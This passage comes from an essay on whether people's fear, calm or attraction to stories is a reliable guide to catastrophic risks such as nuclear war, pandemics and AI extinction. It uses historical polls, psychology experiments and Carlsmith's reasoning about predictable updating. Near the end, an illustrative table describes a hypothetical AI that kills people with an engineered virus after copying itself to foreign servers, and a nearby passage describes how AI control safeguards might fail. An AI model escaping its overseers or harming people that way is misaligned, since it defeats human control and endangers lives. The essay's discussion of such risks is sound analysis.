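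Smith concludes that the public did not panic. But the interviews began only a day before the two governments reached a settlement on October 28, so many people must have been describing their relief. Some had been terrified during the week itself, including University of Michigan students who told researchers that they had felt numb and helpless.

Expectations of war were unusually low the following April, and it's hard to say whether this was a mistake. The two governments had come close to a nuclear war, which suggests that such wars can easily happen, but both had backed down, which suggests that leaders will go to great lengths to prevent one.

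### From apathy to alarm and back

In the 1950s many Americans had also feared fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 radioactive strontium-90 began appearing in wheat and milk, as *From Activism to Apathy* recounts. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Public concern about nuclear weapons then faded and stayed low until about 1980. Over the same years, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads to roughly 30,000.

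The apathy may still have been reasonable, since relations between the two governments improved for part of this period and more warheads don't necessarily make a war more likely. But much of the earlier fear had been about fallout in milk. Once the tests moved underground, people stopped hearing about fallout, and much of their worry about nuclear war seems to have faded too.

Concern rose again in the early 1980s. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans thought there was at least a 50% chance of a world war in the next ten years, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. By 1989 the figure was 29%. Some people apparently believed what they told pollsters. In telephone surveys in 1990, those who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving money. People have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money, but other differences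 between savers and non-savers could also explain the link.

The rise and fall broadly matched the danger. Relations between the superpowers were very bad in 1983 and much better by 1989. But some of the danger was again hidden from the public. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Americans were not told about this at the time, so it could not have added to their fear. In November, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed parts of the Soviet leadership, though historians disagree about how much.

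Most of these polls measured what people expected rather than how frightened they were. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, found a wide gap between the two. The average person in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three, and about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried about it.

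People's feelings also depended on their general outlook. In one study that Fiske describes, "hedonists" thought nuclear war quite probable and concluded that they should enjoy themselves while they could, but were only moderately worried. "Romanticists" trusted human goodness to prevent a war and worried little. People who favored disarmament worried most. So no one could have estimated the danger from how worried people were without first knowing their outlook.

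Fiske also concluded that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little in four decades, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 76% to 19%. Part of the explanation may be that she was mainly describing how people pictured nuclear war and how likely they thought it was in the long run. A woman might believe all her life that the chance of a nuclear war before she dies is one in three, and still change her estimate for the next five years whenever there is a crisis.

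*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people perceived less nuclear risk for decades after the Cold War, until Russia's war in Ukraine raised their concern again. Yet during that period, in January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase. Researchers would need frequent, consistent surveys to tell how well people's fears have followed the danger since then. Kause and colleagues found 256 suitable articles, but many reported scattered, one-off studies.

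### A comet and a virus

In February 1910 American newspapers reported that astronomers had found cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the tail of Halley's comet. The Earth was due to pass through or near the tail in May. According to the New York Times, the French astronomer Camille Flammarion thought the gas might end all life on the planet. Some people stuffed rags into their keyholes, and others bought "comet pills". Most astronomers said there was no danger, because the gas in a comet's tail is far too thin to poison anyone. The comet passed in May and nobody was harmed.

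The frightened people were right that cyanogen is deadly and that the comet contained it, but they hadn't considered the quantity. Many others had worked this out in advance. The Earth had also probably passed through another comet's tail in 1861, again without harm. Whether frightened or amused, a person in 1910 needed to look at the density of the tail to judge the risk.

A hundred and ten years later, many people in Europe and America thought that alarm about a new virus in China was an overreaction. On February 1, 2020, the US Surgeon General told Americans that their risk from the coronavirus was low and that they should get a flu shot. The day before, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung had estimated in *The Lancet* that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by January 25, far more than the official count, and that the number was doubling every 6.4 days. At that rate,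 infections would multiply about 2,000-fold in ten weeks. The World Health Organization has since estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

The people who were alarmed about COVID-19 in January 2020 were right, but they were not all equally good judges of risk. Those who had read estimates of the number of infections had a strong reason for alarm and were worth listening to. An American who panicked about SARS in 2003, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020 was right only the last time, and his friends could have learned little from his latest panic.

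When fear comes from a judgment of risk, it can be no better a guide to the risk than that judgment. *Fear in the Chinese Population*, which draws on a survey from early in the pandemic, found that people who saw a higher risk were more afraid, and that more fearful people were more inclined to avoid danger. The researchers assumed in their statistical model that the perceived risk caused the fear, but one survey can't rule out that fear also raised the perceived risk.

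Picking more cases like the virus or more cases like the comet could easily make fear look wise or foolish. Historians can't measure how reliable alarm is, because they have no complete list of what large numbers of people have feared, including the fears now forgotten, or of the disasters that nobody feared in time.

### The prophecies that nobody survives

Even with complete lists, the record would be misleading about extinction, because no one would be left to record a correct prophecy of the end of the world. People often point out that the many past prophecies were all wrong, but the same would be true in any history written by survivors.

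Survivors will always find that past prophecies of extinction failed, whether the prophets were usually mistaken or usually right about the danger. Suppose there are 1,000 planets, each with a prophet who warns of a particular catastrophe. On 100 of them the danger is real and has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and on the other 900 the prophet is mistaken. Everyone dies on about 50 planets, and historians on the remaining 950 record that the prophecy failed. If the danger is real on 800 planets instead, everyone dies on about 400, and historians on the remaining 600 still record that the prophecy failed.

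The historians' survival is still some evidence against the prophets' warnings. In the version with 100 endangered planets, 50 of the 950 survivors had been in real danger. A historian who started with a credence of 10% that her prophet's warning was well founded should therefore lower it to about 5%. That is a substantial change, but it is far from enough to show that the prophet was foolish.

Her survival is some evidence that the catastrophe was never going to happen. Some people would say that she shouldn't change her mind at all, because she could never have observed anything except survival, but the philosopher John Leslie had a good reply. Suppose that 50 expert marksmen fire at a condemned man and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, because he is much more likely to be alive if they did. In the same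 way, people are more likely to be alive if a catastrophe was never going to happen. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat such observations, and the disagreement matters most when the chance of dying was high.

Many failed prophecies are stronger evidence than one. If each of 20 prophecies had carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 12% chance of surviving them all. If each had carried a 1% chance, humanity's chance of survival would have been about 82%. So a long run of failures counts quite strongly against the idea that prophecies of doom usually come with a 10% risk, though not against a risk of 1%. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the warnings about AI resemble the earlier ones. We can't assume that a prediction based on a dream has the same error rate as one based on how engineers train machines, so people who dismiss AI risk because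 the comet was harmless need a reason to group the two warnings together.

How a prophecy failed also matters. The warning about Halley's comet would have failed even if the gas had killed a million people, but it made nobody ill. If poisonous comets were a serious danger, we would expect some smaller disasters as well as total ones that leave no witnesses. Survivors can observe the smaller disasters, so their absence is much better evidence than survival alone. The record on nuclear war is less comforting. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but there have been false alarms, accidents and at least one crisis in which leaders on both sides thought that war was close. Anyone who wants to learn from past fears should probably start with near misses like these, because people survive to study them.

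### What fear does well

During the Cuban missile crisis, the people in the Illinois survey thought more about the bomb and less about almost everything else, including money and health. Fear seems to direct people's attention much better than it helps them estimate risk, which fits Brady's view that fear is useful as a prompt to look for reasons.

But fear can also skew what people pay attention to. In an experiment, Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson made some Americans anxious about immigration and then let them choose what to read. The anxious people were more drawn to threatening stories, remembered them better and agreed with them more. Someone anxious about AI could correct for this by deciding in advance to also read the best case against the danger, or by asking a calmer friend to check her reasoning.

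Fear of fallout also led people to measure it, which was more useful than reading more about it. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Strontium-90 from fallout collects in growing teeth because it behaves like calcium, so the researchers could measure how much of it children had absorbed. They found that the amount had risen with the bomb tests. Parents sent in the teeth because they were worried, but their worry did not affect the measurements, and teeth without any strontium-90 would have given them a good reason to stop worrying.

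## Does indifference show that the risk is small?

Frightened people often misjudge risks, so someone who feels nothing when she hears the argument that AI could cause human extinction may suspect that she sees the risk more clearly than they do. If she feels nothing because she thinks the argument is bad, her calm is not further evidence against it. It is harder to say whether calm should lower the estimate of someone who can't find anything wrong with the argument and puts the risk at 10%, but still doesn't feel alarmed.

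### The case for trusting calm

She might be calm because she has noticed a flaw in the argument but can't put it into words. Suppose a friend shows her a ten-line proof that 1 equals 2. She checks every line, can't find the mistake and rejects the proof anyway. She is right to, because one line divides by zero. A single bad step can make a long argument fail, and people can sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is, as the nurses did with infected babies.

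Calm also protects people from clever talkers. Someone who acted on every argument she couldn't refute would soon lose her savings to con artists, who have far more practice at inventing reasons to invest than their victims have at refuting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about AI risk, warns that people who ask others to ignore their gut feelings are sometimes trying to get past an important defense.

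But the woman's gut feeling has a basis in both of these cases. She is more certain that 1 isn't 2 than she could be of any ten-line proof, and she has dealt with pushy people all her life. She may be calm about AI only because nothing like human extinction has ever happened to her, which would be just as true if the danger were real.

Someone who dismisses every strange conclusion can have an excellent record even if her gut feelings don't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Suppose she hears 100 arguments for startling conclusions over her lifetime, of which 5 are correct, and none of them moves her. She was right 95 times, but she felt the same about the 5 correct arguments as about the rest. Her record gives her a good reason to start with a low credence in any startling conclusion. If she then lowers it again because she feels calm, she is counting the same evidence twice.

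### How Carlsmith came to trust his gut less

Carlsmith was once in much the same position as this woman, as he describes in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he first heard about the subject at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Then he read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and took the argument seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war and body bags when he thought about pandemics, but for AI he had only a vague idea of tiny robots. One night at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he asked someone how to imagine AI killing everybody, and the person answered "whirling knives".

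Many of the people Carlsmith met through his work felt the same way. The argument had convinced them, but at a gut level they still expected life to go on as normal. At the time, Carlsmith took this as an important warning that the argument might be wrong, and he tried to resolve the conflict. He still thinks that people who don't feel or act as though they believe something should ask why, but he now gives his gut skepticism about AI less weight.

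One of Carlsmith's reasons comes from war. A young man who enlists may know that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will probably die, but surrounded by flags and smiling relatives, he doesn't feel it until he gets there. Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace, who ran the survey of eleven arguments: "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." She points out that the Second World War was abstract in 1935 and later became very concrete.

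His other example is death. Nearly everyone knows that they will die, but many people only feel it when a doctor shows them a scan and says they have months to live. The patient's shock is partly reasonable, since she had hoped for more time. But she already knew that she would die, and her earlier feeling that she wouldn't was hardly evidence against it.

Carlsmith chose dangers that we know to be real, but people can also stay calm about distant dangers that turn out not to be. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Some of his readers presumably believed him and stayed calm anyway, and famines of that size never came. Carlsmith's examples are therefore a good reason to give people's calm little weight as evidence, but they are no reason to think that AI is dangerous.

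He also noticed that his gut reactions had been unreliable about AI in particular. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he was startled when he first used one of the new models. In April 2023 he opened a paper about a small simulated town where 25 AI characters spread invitations to a Valentine's Day party. Looking at the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we are all living in a computer simulation. But a year earlier he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a thing, so he had learned almost nothing new.

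If his gut response could change when he saw what he already expected, it had not been based on what he knew. This is one man's memory of his own reactions, and he was already more worried about AI than most people. Still, it suggests that his gut responds mainly to things he can see and try out, so he may feel no alarm about a real danger that he can't observe in this way.

### Dangers that people only read about

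Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, asks why global warming frightened climate scientists but not most of the public. She distinguishes between learning about a risk from experience and from a description, and reports an experiment that compared the two. People chose between two decks of cards. One held 50 cards worth $9 each. The other held 45 cards worth $10 and 5 worth nothing, so its cards were also worth $9 on average. Among people who learned about the decks by drawing as many cards as they liked, 24% chose the deck of $9 cards for the draw that counted, compared with 72% of those who saw charts of the odds instead.

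People who sample cards can easily miss the bad ones. Someone who draws five times from the risky deck, putting the card back each time, has a 59% chance of never seeing a zero. Weber explains that people also give more weight to recent draws, so someone who has just drawn a zero tends to overreact. She concludes that people who learn from experience worry too little about rare events on average, but too much just after one has happened.

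Reading about AI extinction might even make people worry too much, because a description can lead them to give a rare harm too much weight. Weber gives the example of childhood vaccination. Parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine sometimes refuse it, while doctors, who remember thousands of children who were fine, recommend it.

Most people have read that AI might kill everyone, but they have also used chatbots many times, for things like recipes, without coming to any harm. Their experience is good evidence that chatbots are safe for those uses. But the argument for extinction is about systems that nobody has built yet, and nobody could learn to fear extinction by experiencing it, because nobody would survive. People's experience would therefore make them calm whether the risk was large or small.

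Distance in time has a similar effect. Weber describes research by Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman on how people think about the future. People think of a conference two years away as an abstract commitment, but a conference on Monday makes them think of packing and a flight. Abstract events have fewer of the associations that stir emotion. The name of a risk can also matter. Reports about "mad cow disease" scare people more than reports that use its scientific name, and "existential risk from misaligned AI" may scare people less because it sounds similarly technical.

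Global warming was a real problem in 2006 even though it frightened few people. But we know that from measurements of the climate, and a skeptic can fairly reply that there are no comparable measurements of the risk from superintelligence. Weber's work helps explain how people could stay calm about a serious danger, but we need evidence about AI itself to judge whether it is one.

### Too many deaths to feel

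People may also feel little about extinction because so many would die. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for the way survivors of Hiroshima stopped feeling in order to cope. Slovic has applied it to people who read about large numbers of deaths. In a 1997 study, he and his colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Saving 9,000 people seemed less worthwhile when many more were at risk, although it would matter just as much to the people saved.

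The philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) had come to a similar view by thinking about the atomic bomb. He wrote of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A few people can build and drop a bomb that kills 100,000, but none of them can picture 100,000 deaths or grieve for them. Anders called his own generation "inverted utopians" because they were building something they couldn't imagine, whereas utopians imagine a world they can't build. He thought some events are too large to provoke a reaction.

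If Anders was right that people can't picture extinction, we should expect most of them to be calm about it whether it is close or very unlikely. Anders had independent evidence that the bomb was dangerous, because it had destroyed two cities. Someone who believes in AI risk and dismisses every calm listener as numb still needs a reason to think the danger is real.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people see extinction as a special kind of disaster. In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then judged which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. The first step is worse if the deaths matter most, because it kills four times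 as many people, but the second is worse if the loss of humanity's whole future matters most.

Without further prompting, only 23% of the British participants chose the second step. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to different versions of the question and repeated the study with Americans.

| Version of the question | British people who chose the second step | Americans who chose the second step |
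|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the immediate deaths, and that 80% of humanity is already so many that the other 20% hardly seem to make a difference. When the victims were zebras, people presumably felt less for each animal and thought more about the species. The sterilization result is less certain, because in the American sample its difference from the first version could have been due to chance.

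People who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause answered very differently. Of the 28 who read the first version, 24 chose the second step. This group and the general public may react differently to a warning about AI partly because they are thinking about different losses, even if they agree about the probability.

The reminder roughly doubled the share who chose the second step, without telling anyone how likely extinction was. In a summary of the study, Schubert (2019) suggests that people's views on extinction may be unusually unstable because most have hardly thought about it. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since it put "the long-term consequences" in bold type. Choosing the first step isn't a mistake, since a person can reasonably care more about the people alive now than about trillions who might live later. But if a short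 reminder can change how bad extinction seems, how calm people are about it probably depends a lot on what they happen to have in mind.

People can also treat extinction as a low priority without thinking it improbable. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely humanity was to go extinct from any cause within about a century. The median answer was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. In another survey, Americans ranked eight issues by importance, and reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind law and order and ahead of transportation. Most Americans in the first survey didn't think the problem was hopeless either, since 92% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

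Those Americans also said how likely extinction would have to be before it should become society's top priority, and the median answer was 30%. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered their median answer for human extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. Thinking about the city seems to have made them notice how much larger the world is. Yet the two halves gave extinction about the same priority when they weighed it against issues like healthcare and education.

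The 5% is only a rough figure. In a further experiment, people who had spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences gave a median estimate of 5%, compared with 12% for people who hadn't. If such a short lesson can change the typical answer that much, many people probably don't have a firm estimate. Even so, the public's lack of urgency doesn't show that most people have thought about extinction and judged the risk negligible.

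### The calm of other people

People also judge danger by how those around them react. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. Another ten students each sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. According to the researchers' account, quoted in the blog post *The Smoke-Filled Room* (Alex, 2008), only one of the ten reported it. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes and kept working on their questionnaires, though they coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their faces.

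The result doesn't depend entirely on actors. Latané and Darley also put ordinary students in the room in groups of three, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups. If each student had judged independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, about 98% of groups would have reported it, and a group's silence would have been excellent evidence that nothing was wrong. These are small numbers, but they suggest that the calm of a group can be much weaker evidence than it looks. The same could be true of an office where nobody seems worried about AI.

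Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, applied the experiment to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he argues that people in such a room mainly worry about looking foolish. Everyone hears a fire alarm, so they all know they can leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false and smoke coming under a door is stronger evidence of fire. Yudkowsky thought that no event would let people act on the risk from AI without embarrassment in the same way, and that people waiting for one would wait too long.

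The students who hadn't reported the smoke gave Latané and Darley a different explanation. They said they had decided it wasn't from a fire. They thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas". They may have been making excuses, but if they were honest, other people's calm had changed what they believed as well as what they dared to do. A reader whose friends are all relaxed about AI may be hiding her worry from them, or may have stopped worrying because of them.

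A companion experiment shows that people who do nothing can still be upset. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let participants overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Those who thought others could hear it too were slower to get help, even though they couldn't see how the others reacted. According to a summary by Lisanne van Rossum, the participants who didn't act were, if anything, more emotional than those who did, and seemed torn about what to do until it was too late. Many people who do nothing about AI may feel the same, especially since they can assume experts and governments are dealing with it.

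Bystanders do better outside the laboratory. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, describes a study of video footage of real conflicts in three places. At least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and this was most likely when many people were around. Each person could still be less likely to act in a crowd. If each of ten bystanders has only a 20% chance of stepping in, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. A fight is also easier to recognize than a fire when the smoke might be steam, and the evidence about AI is ambiguous, more like the smoke than the fight.

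Grace replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that real alarms work as he described, since people often ignore them, and she objected to the idea that a group without an alarm is helpless. Groups can gradually come to take a danger seriously through evidence and open discussion. She suggested making it less embarrassing to express concern, rather than waiting for an event to do so all at once.

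Events since then fit Grace's picture better than the idea of an alarm that never sounds. By September 2026, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so admitting to that view can't be very embarrassing. Other people's calm is therefore somewhat more informative than it was in 2017, because fewer of them are likely to be hiding their worry. In some circles, there may now be pressure to sound worried. An AI safety researcher who privately thinks the danger is small has reasons to keep that to herself, and her colleagues may overestimate how much they all agree.

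### Expecting to be frightened later

Some people are calm now but expect to become frightened when AI gets better. Carlsmith uses an example to explain what is wrong with this. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a coming model, which he calls GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, her credence in an AI catastrophe will be 50%. If it isn't, her credence will be 10%. Her credence today should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

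80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

She can predict that her credence will probably go up, because there is an 80% chance that it will rise by 8 points, from 42% to 50%. But there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, to 10%. The expected rise (80% of 8) and the expected fall (20% of 32) are both 6.4 points, so her expected change is zero. If it were anything else, she would already have reason to change her credence.

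Carlsmith thinks people go wrong when the future model is too distant for them to have a gut reaction to it. A calm person might guess that her credence in catastrophe would be 20% if the model turned out to be scary smart, and so arrive at 18% today. When she meets the scary smart model, her credence jumps to 50%. Suppose she had promised that, if the model was scary smart, she would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She expected to value the ticket at $20, which made the deal look good, but she now values it at $50 and has to sell at a loss. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the example shows that her two estimates are inconsistent.

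The same reasoning limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Suppose a man's credence is 10%, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will later reach 20%. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, his average future credence is 60% of 20%, or 12%, which is more than his current 10%. He can give the rise to 20% at most a 50% chance, because 50% of 20% is 10%. In general, nobody should think their credence has more than a 50% chance of ever doubling, or more than a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold.

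Suppose the bored reader puts the risk at 1%. He also thinks there is an 80% chance that the next big model will be impressive enough to frighten him, and that he would then put the risk at 20%. His estimate today should be at least 80% of 20%, or 16%. An estimate of 1% is consistent only if he thinks there is at most a 5% chance that it will rise to 20%.

The rule only applies to changes of mind that he expects to be reasonable, so he doesn't have to conclude that the risk is 16%. He may decide that his future fright would be a mistake, just as a man with a phobia of flying knows he will overestimate the chance of a crash once he is on the plane. Or he may expect to feel frightened without thinking that extinction is any more likely. But if he expects to think the risk is higher after seeing the next model, and believes he would be right to, he already has reason to be less calm.

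Carlsmith noticed a similar mistake in his own thinking. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced systems by then at 65%. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He trusts his future self's reaction because he will have seen more by then, though he admits that this is a judgment call.

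The limits are very strict for extreme estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad has given the risk as 0.00002%, or one in five million. On that figure, there should be at most a one in 10,000 chance that he will ever put it at 0.2%. Thorstad has since called even this number too generous, and he doubts that it makes sense to estimate the risk at all. The rule is just as strict for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate thinks there is a 0.01% chance that everything goes well, and should give at most a 1% chance to ever seeing enough good news to raise that to 1%.

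Someone who is mostly unworried can reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. They will most likely see no sign when they get there and raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects advanced AI but thinks it will probably be safe may worry a little more each year as it gets closer. But a passenger who went from 8% to 50% after seeing no sign would have either learned something else or badly misjudged the odds before.

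Feelings about AI also change from day to day. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he can hardly remember why he was worried. Suppose a man's credence that AI will cause extinction rises from 20% to 30% and falls back to 20%, ten times over. If he were responding only to evidence, the chance of each rise would be at most two-thirds and the chance of each fall at most seven-eighths, so the chance of all twenty changes would be under half a percent. If he goes through this every month, most of the changes can't be responses to new evidence. Perhaps he thinks of different considerations on different days, as Grace has suggested. In that case his calm on one day is no better a guide to the risk than his alarm on another, and he should try to weigh both days' reasons together.

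Some people will be calmer than they expected when a powerful model arrives. Carlsmith thinks this calm should also count as evidence about the risk, since he would be cheating if he trusted his future self only when it was afraid. But people get used to things quickly. When a model does something he once thought would be terrifying, he is still sitting in the same apartment with the same back pain, and it can seem that this can't have been what he was afraid of. Before he lowers his estimate of the risk, he should ask whether the model is easier to control than he expected or whether he has just got used to it.

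### How much calm is worth

The woman who puts the risk at 10% and feels nothing can estimate how much her calm should change that figure. Suppose that 90 of 100 people like her would feel calm if AI were not going to cause extinction, and 85 would still feel calm if it were, because the danger is distant, hard to picture and unlike anything they have lived through. With these invented numbers, her calm should lower her estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%.

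Calm deserves more weight when it comes from experience that could have caused alarm instead, like that of the engineer who gives tasks to an AI agent all day. The woman's gut feeling isn't based on any such experience. If she thinks it reflects a flaw in the argument, she can go through the steps and try to say which one she doesn't believe. She might find that she doubts companies would ever give an AI system enough power to do much harm. That would be a reason to lower her estimate by more than half a point, and other people could check whether it was a good reason.

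## Does it matter that AI extinction makes a good story?

Many people first hear about AI extinction as a story, with a brilliant new creature, scientists who ignore warnings, a race against a rival and the whole world at stake. Few people stop to check a good story, whereas someone who goes through the argument for extinction step by step can find the step she doubts. If people believe the story because it is gripping, some of their fear has nothing to do with the actual danger. Other people dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film, and their confidence may be just as unrelated to it.

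### Absorbed readers

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) had students read "Murder at the Mall", a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. A questionnaire then measured how absorbed they had been, with questions such as whether they could picture the scene and whether their minds had wandered. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers thought such stabbings were more common than the less absorbed readers did. The difference was modest, adding up to about one step across two questions with eight options each.

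Half of the students thought the story was fiction, and the other half thought it was a newspaper report. This made no difference to how absorbed they were and very little to what they believed afterwards.

The first experiment can't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already worried about violence might have found the story more gripping. In a later experiment with a different story, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs matched the story less closely. Another experiment found that absorbed readers noticed fewer things in the story that seemed false. A reader absorbed in an AI scenario may therefore be worse than usual at spotting its weak points.

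Some plots also absorb readers more than others. When the researchers replaced the killer with a clown blowing bubbles, readers were much less absorbed. A story about engineers fixing one dull problem after another has the same disadvantage. Green and Appel (2024) add that absorption depends on the reader and the situation as well as the text, which may partly explain why one reader of the AI argument couldn't sleep and another got bored.

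The general finding holds beyond students who read a murder story in a laboratory. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with more than 24,000 participants. On average, a person who had seen or heard a story held the belief it supported more strongly than about 62% of people who hadn't. Stories meant only to entertain were about as persuasive as those meant to educate, so *The Terminator* could have changed people's beliefs about AI without anyone intending it to.

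But stories may not be much more persuasive than other messages. Rahmani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the 14 comparisons between a story and a plain message with the same content. Researchers who pooled earlier experiments did find that stories were better at changing attitudes and intentions, but not beliefs. The main advantage of a story may be that people choose to watch it. Millions of people have seen a film about a murderous AI, and hardly any of them would have watched a lecture on alignment.

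### More detail, less probability

Stories can also mislead people by being specific. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and their average was 0.47%.

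An invasion and a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension, because every future with both includes a suspension. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Critics suggested that people were only misreading the word "and", but when researchers repeated the best-known version of the problem with 1,032 people, they found the same error and no support for that explanation.

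The invasion made the story convincing because it supplied a reason for the break. The forecasters probably considered how likely a break would be if the Soviets invaded, and paid too little attention to how unlikely the invasion was. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Someone who reads a single scenario about AI also has no simpler version to compare it with.

The forecasters' answers are partly defensible. An analyst who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland learned of a new way for relations to collapse, so he could reasonably raise his estimate. But he should then have raised his estimate of a collapse from any cause, which must be at least as high as his estimate of a collapse after an invasion.

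The example below uses invented numbers to show how many of 1,000 possible futures fit a story about AI as the story grows. Each row keeps the details from the rows above it and adds another.

| What the story now includes | Futures that fit, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| By 2040, an AI system causes a disaster that kills at least a million people | 40 |
| It uses an engineered virus | 20 |
| An engineer had warned her managers, and they ignored her | 10 |
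| They were afraid that a Chinese company would overtake them | 5 |
| The system had already copied itself to servers in Iceland | 1 |

Each added detail answers a question a listener might ask, such as how the AI did it or why nobody stopped it, so the story becomes more convincing. But the details also lower its probability from 4% to 0.1%. Only one in 40 of the disasters happens this way, so a skeptic who proves that the AI could never have reached Iceland hasn't ruled out the other 39.

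Something similar seems to happen in opinion polls. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, before mentioning any possible cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When YouGov then asked about particular causes, 46% were concerned about AI, 52% about climate change, 53% about a pandemic and 66% about nuclear weapons. So at least 23% of respondents said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but hadn't said so when asked about humanity ending in general.

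YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. That is plausible, but being concerned about something isn't the same as thinking it probable, and some people may have become more concerned as they thought about the subject. The three-point gap for AI is also weak evidence on its own, since it is about the size of the poll's margin of error. The nuclear result is much clearer, and nuclear weapons are real, so people making this mistake about a danger doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

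Thinking in stories can also make a risk look too small. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that relying on scenarios biases people toward outcomes that need a series of likely steps and away from outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. A story in which the company notices the problem, the regulators step in and the engineers fix it is also a conjunction, because every step has to happen. Suppose a plan to control AI depends on ten safeguards, each with an independent 95% chance of holding. All ten hold only about 60% of the time. The story in which the plan works is easy to tell, while the 40% chance of failure is spread over many small mishaps, none of which makes a good story.

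### Skynet and Judgment Day

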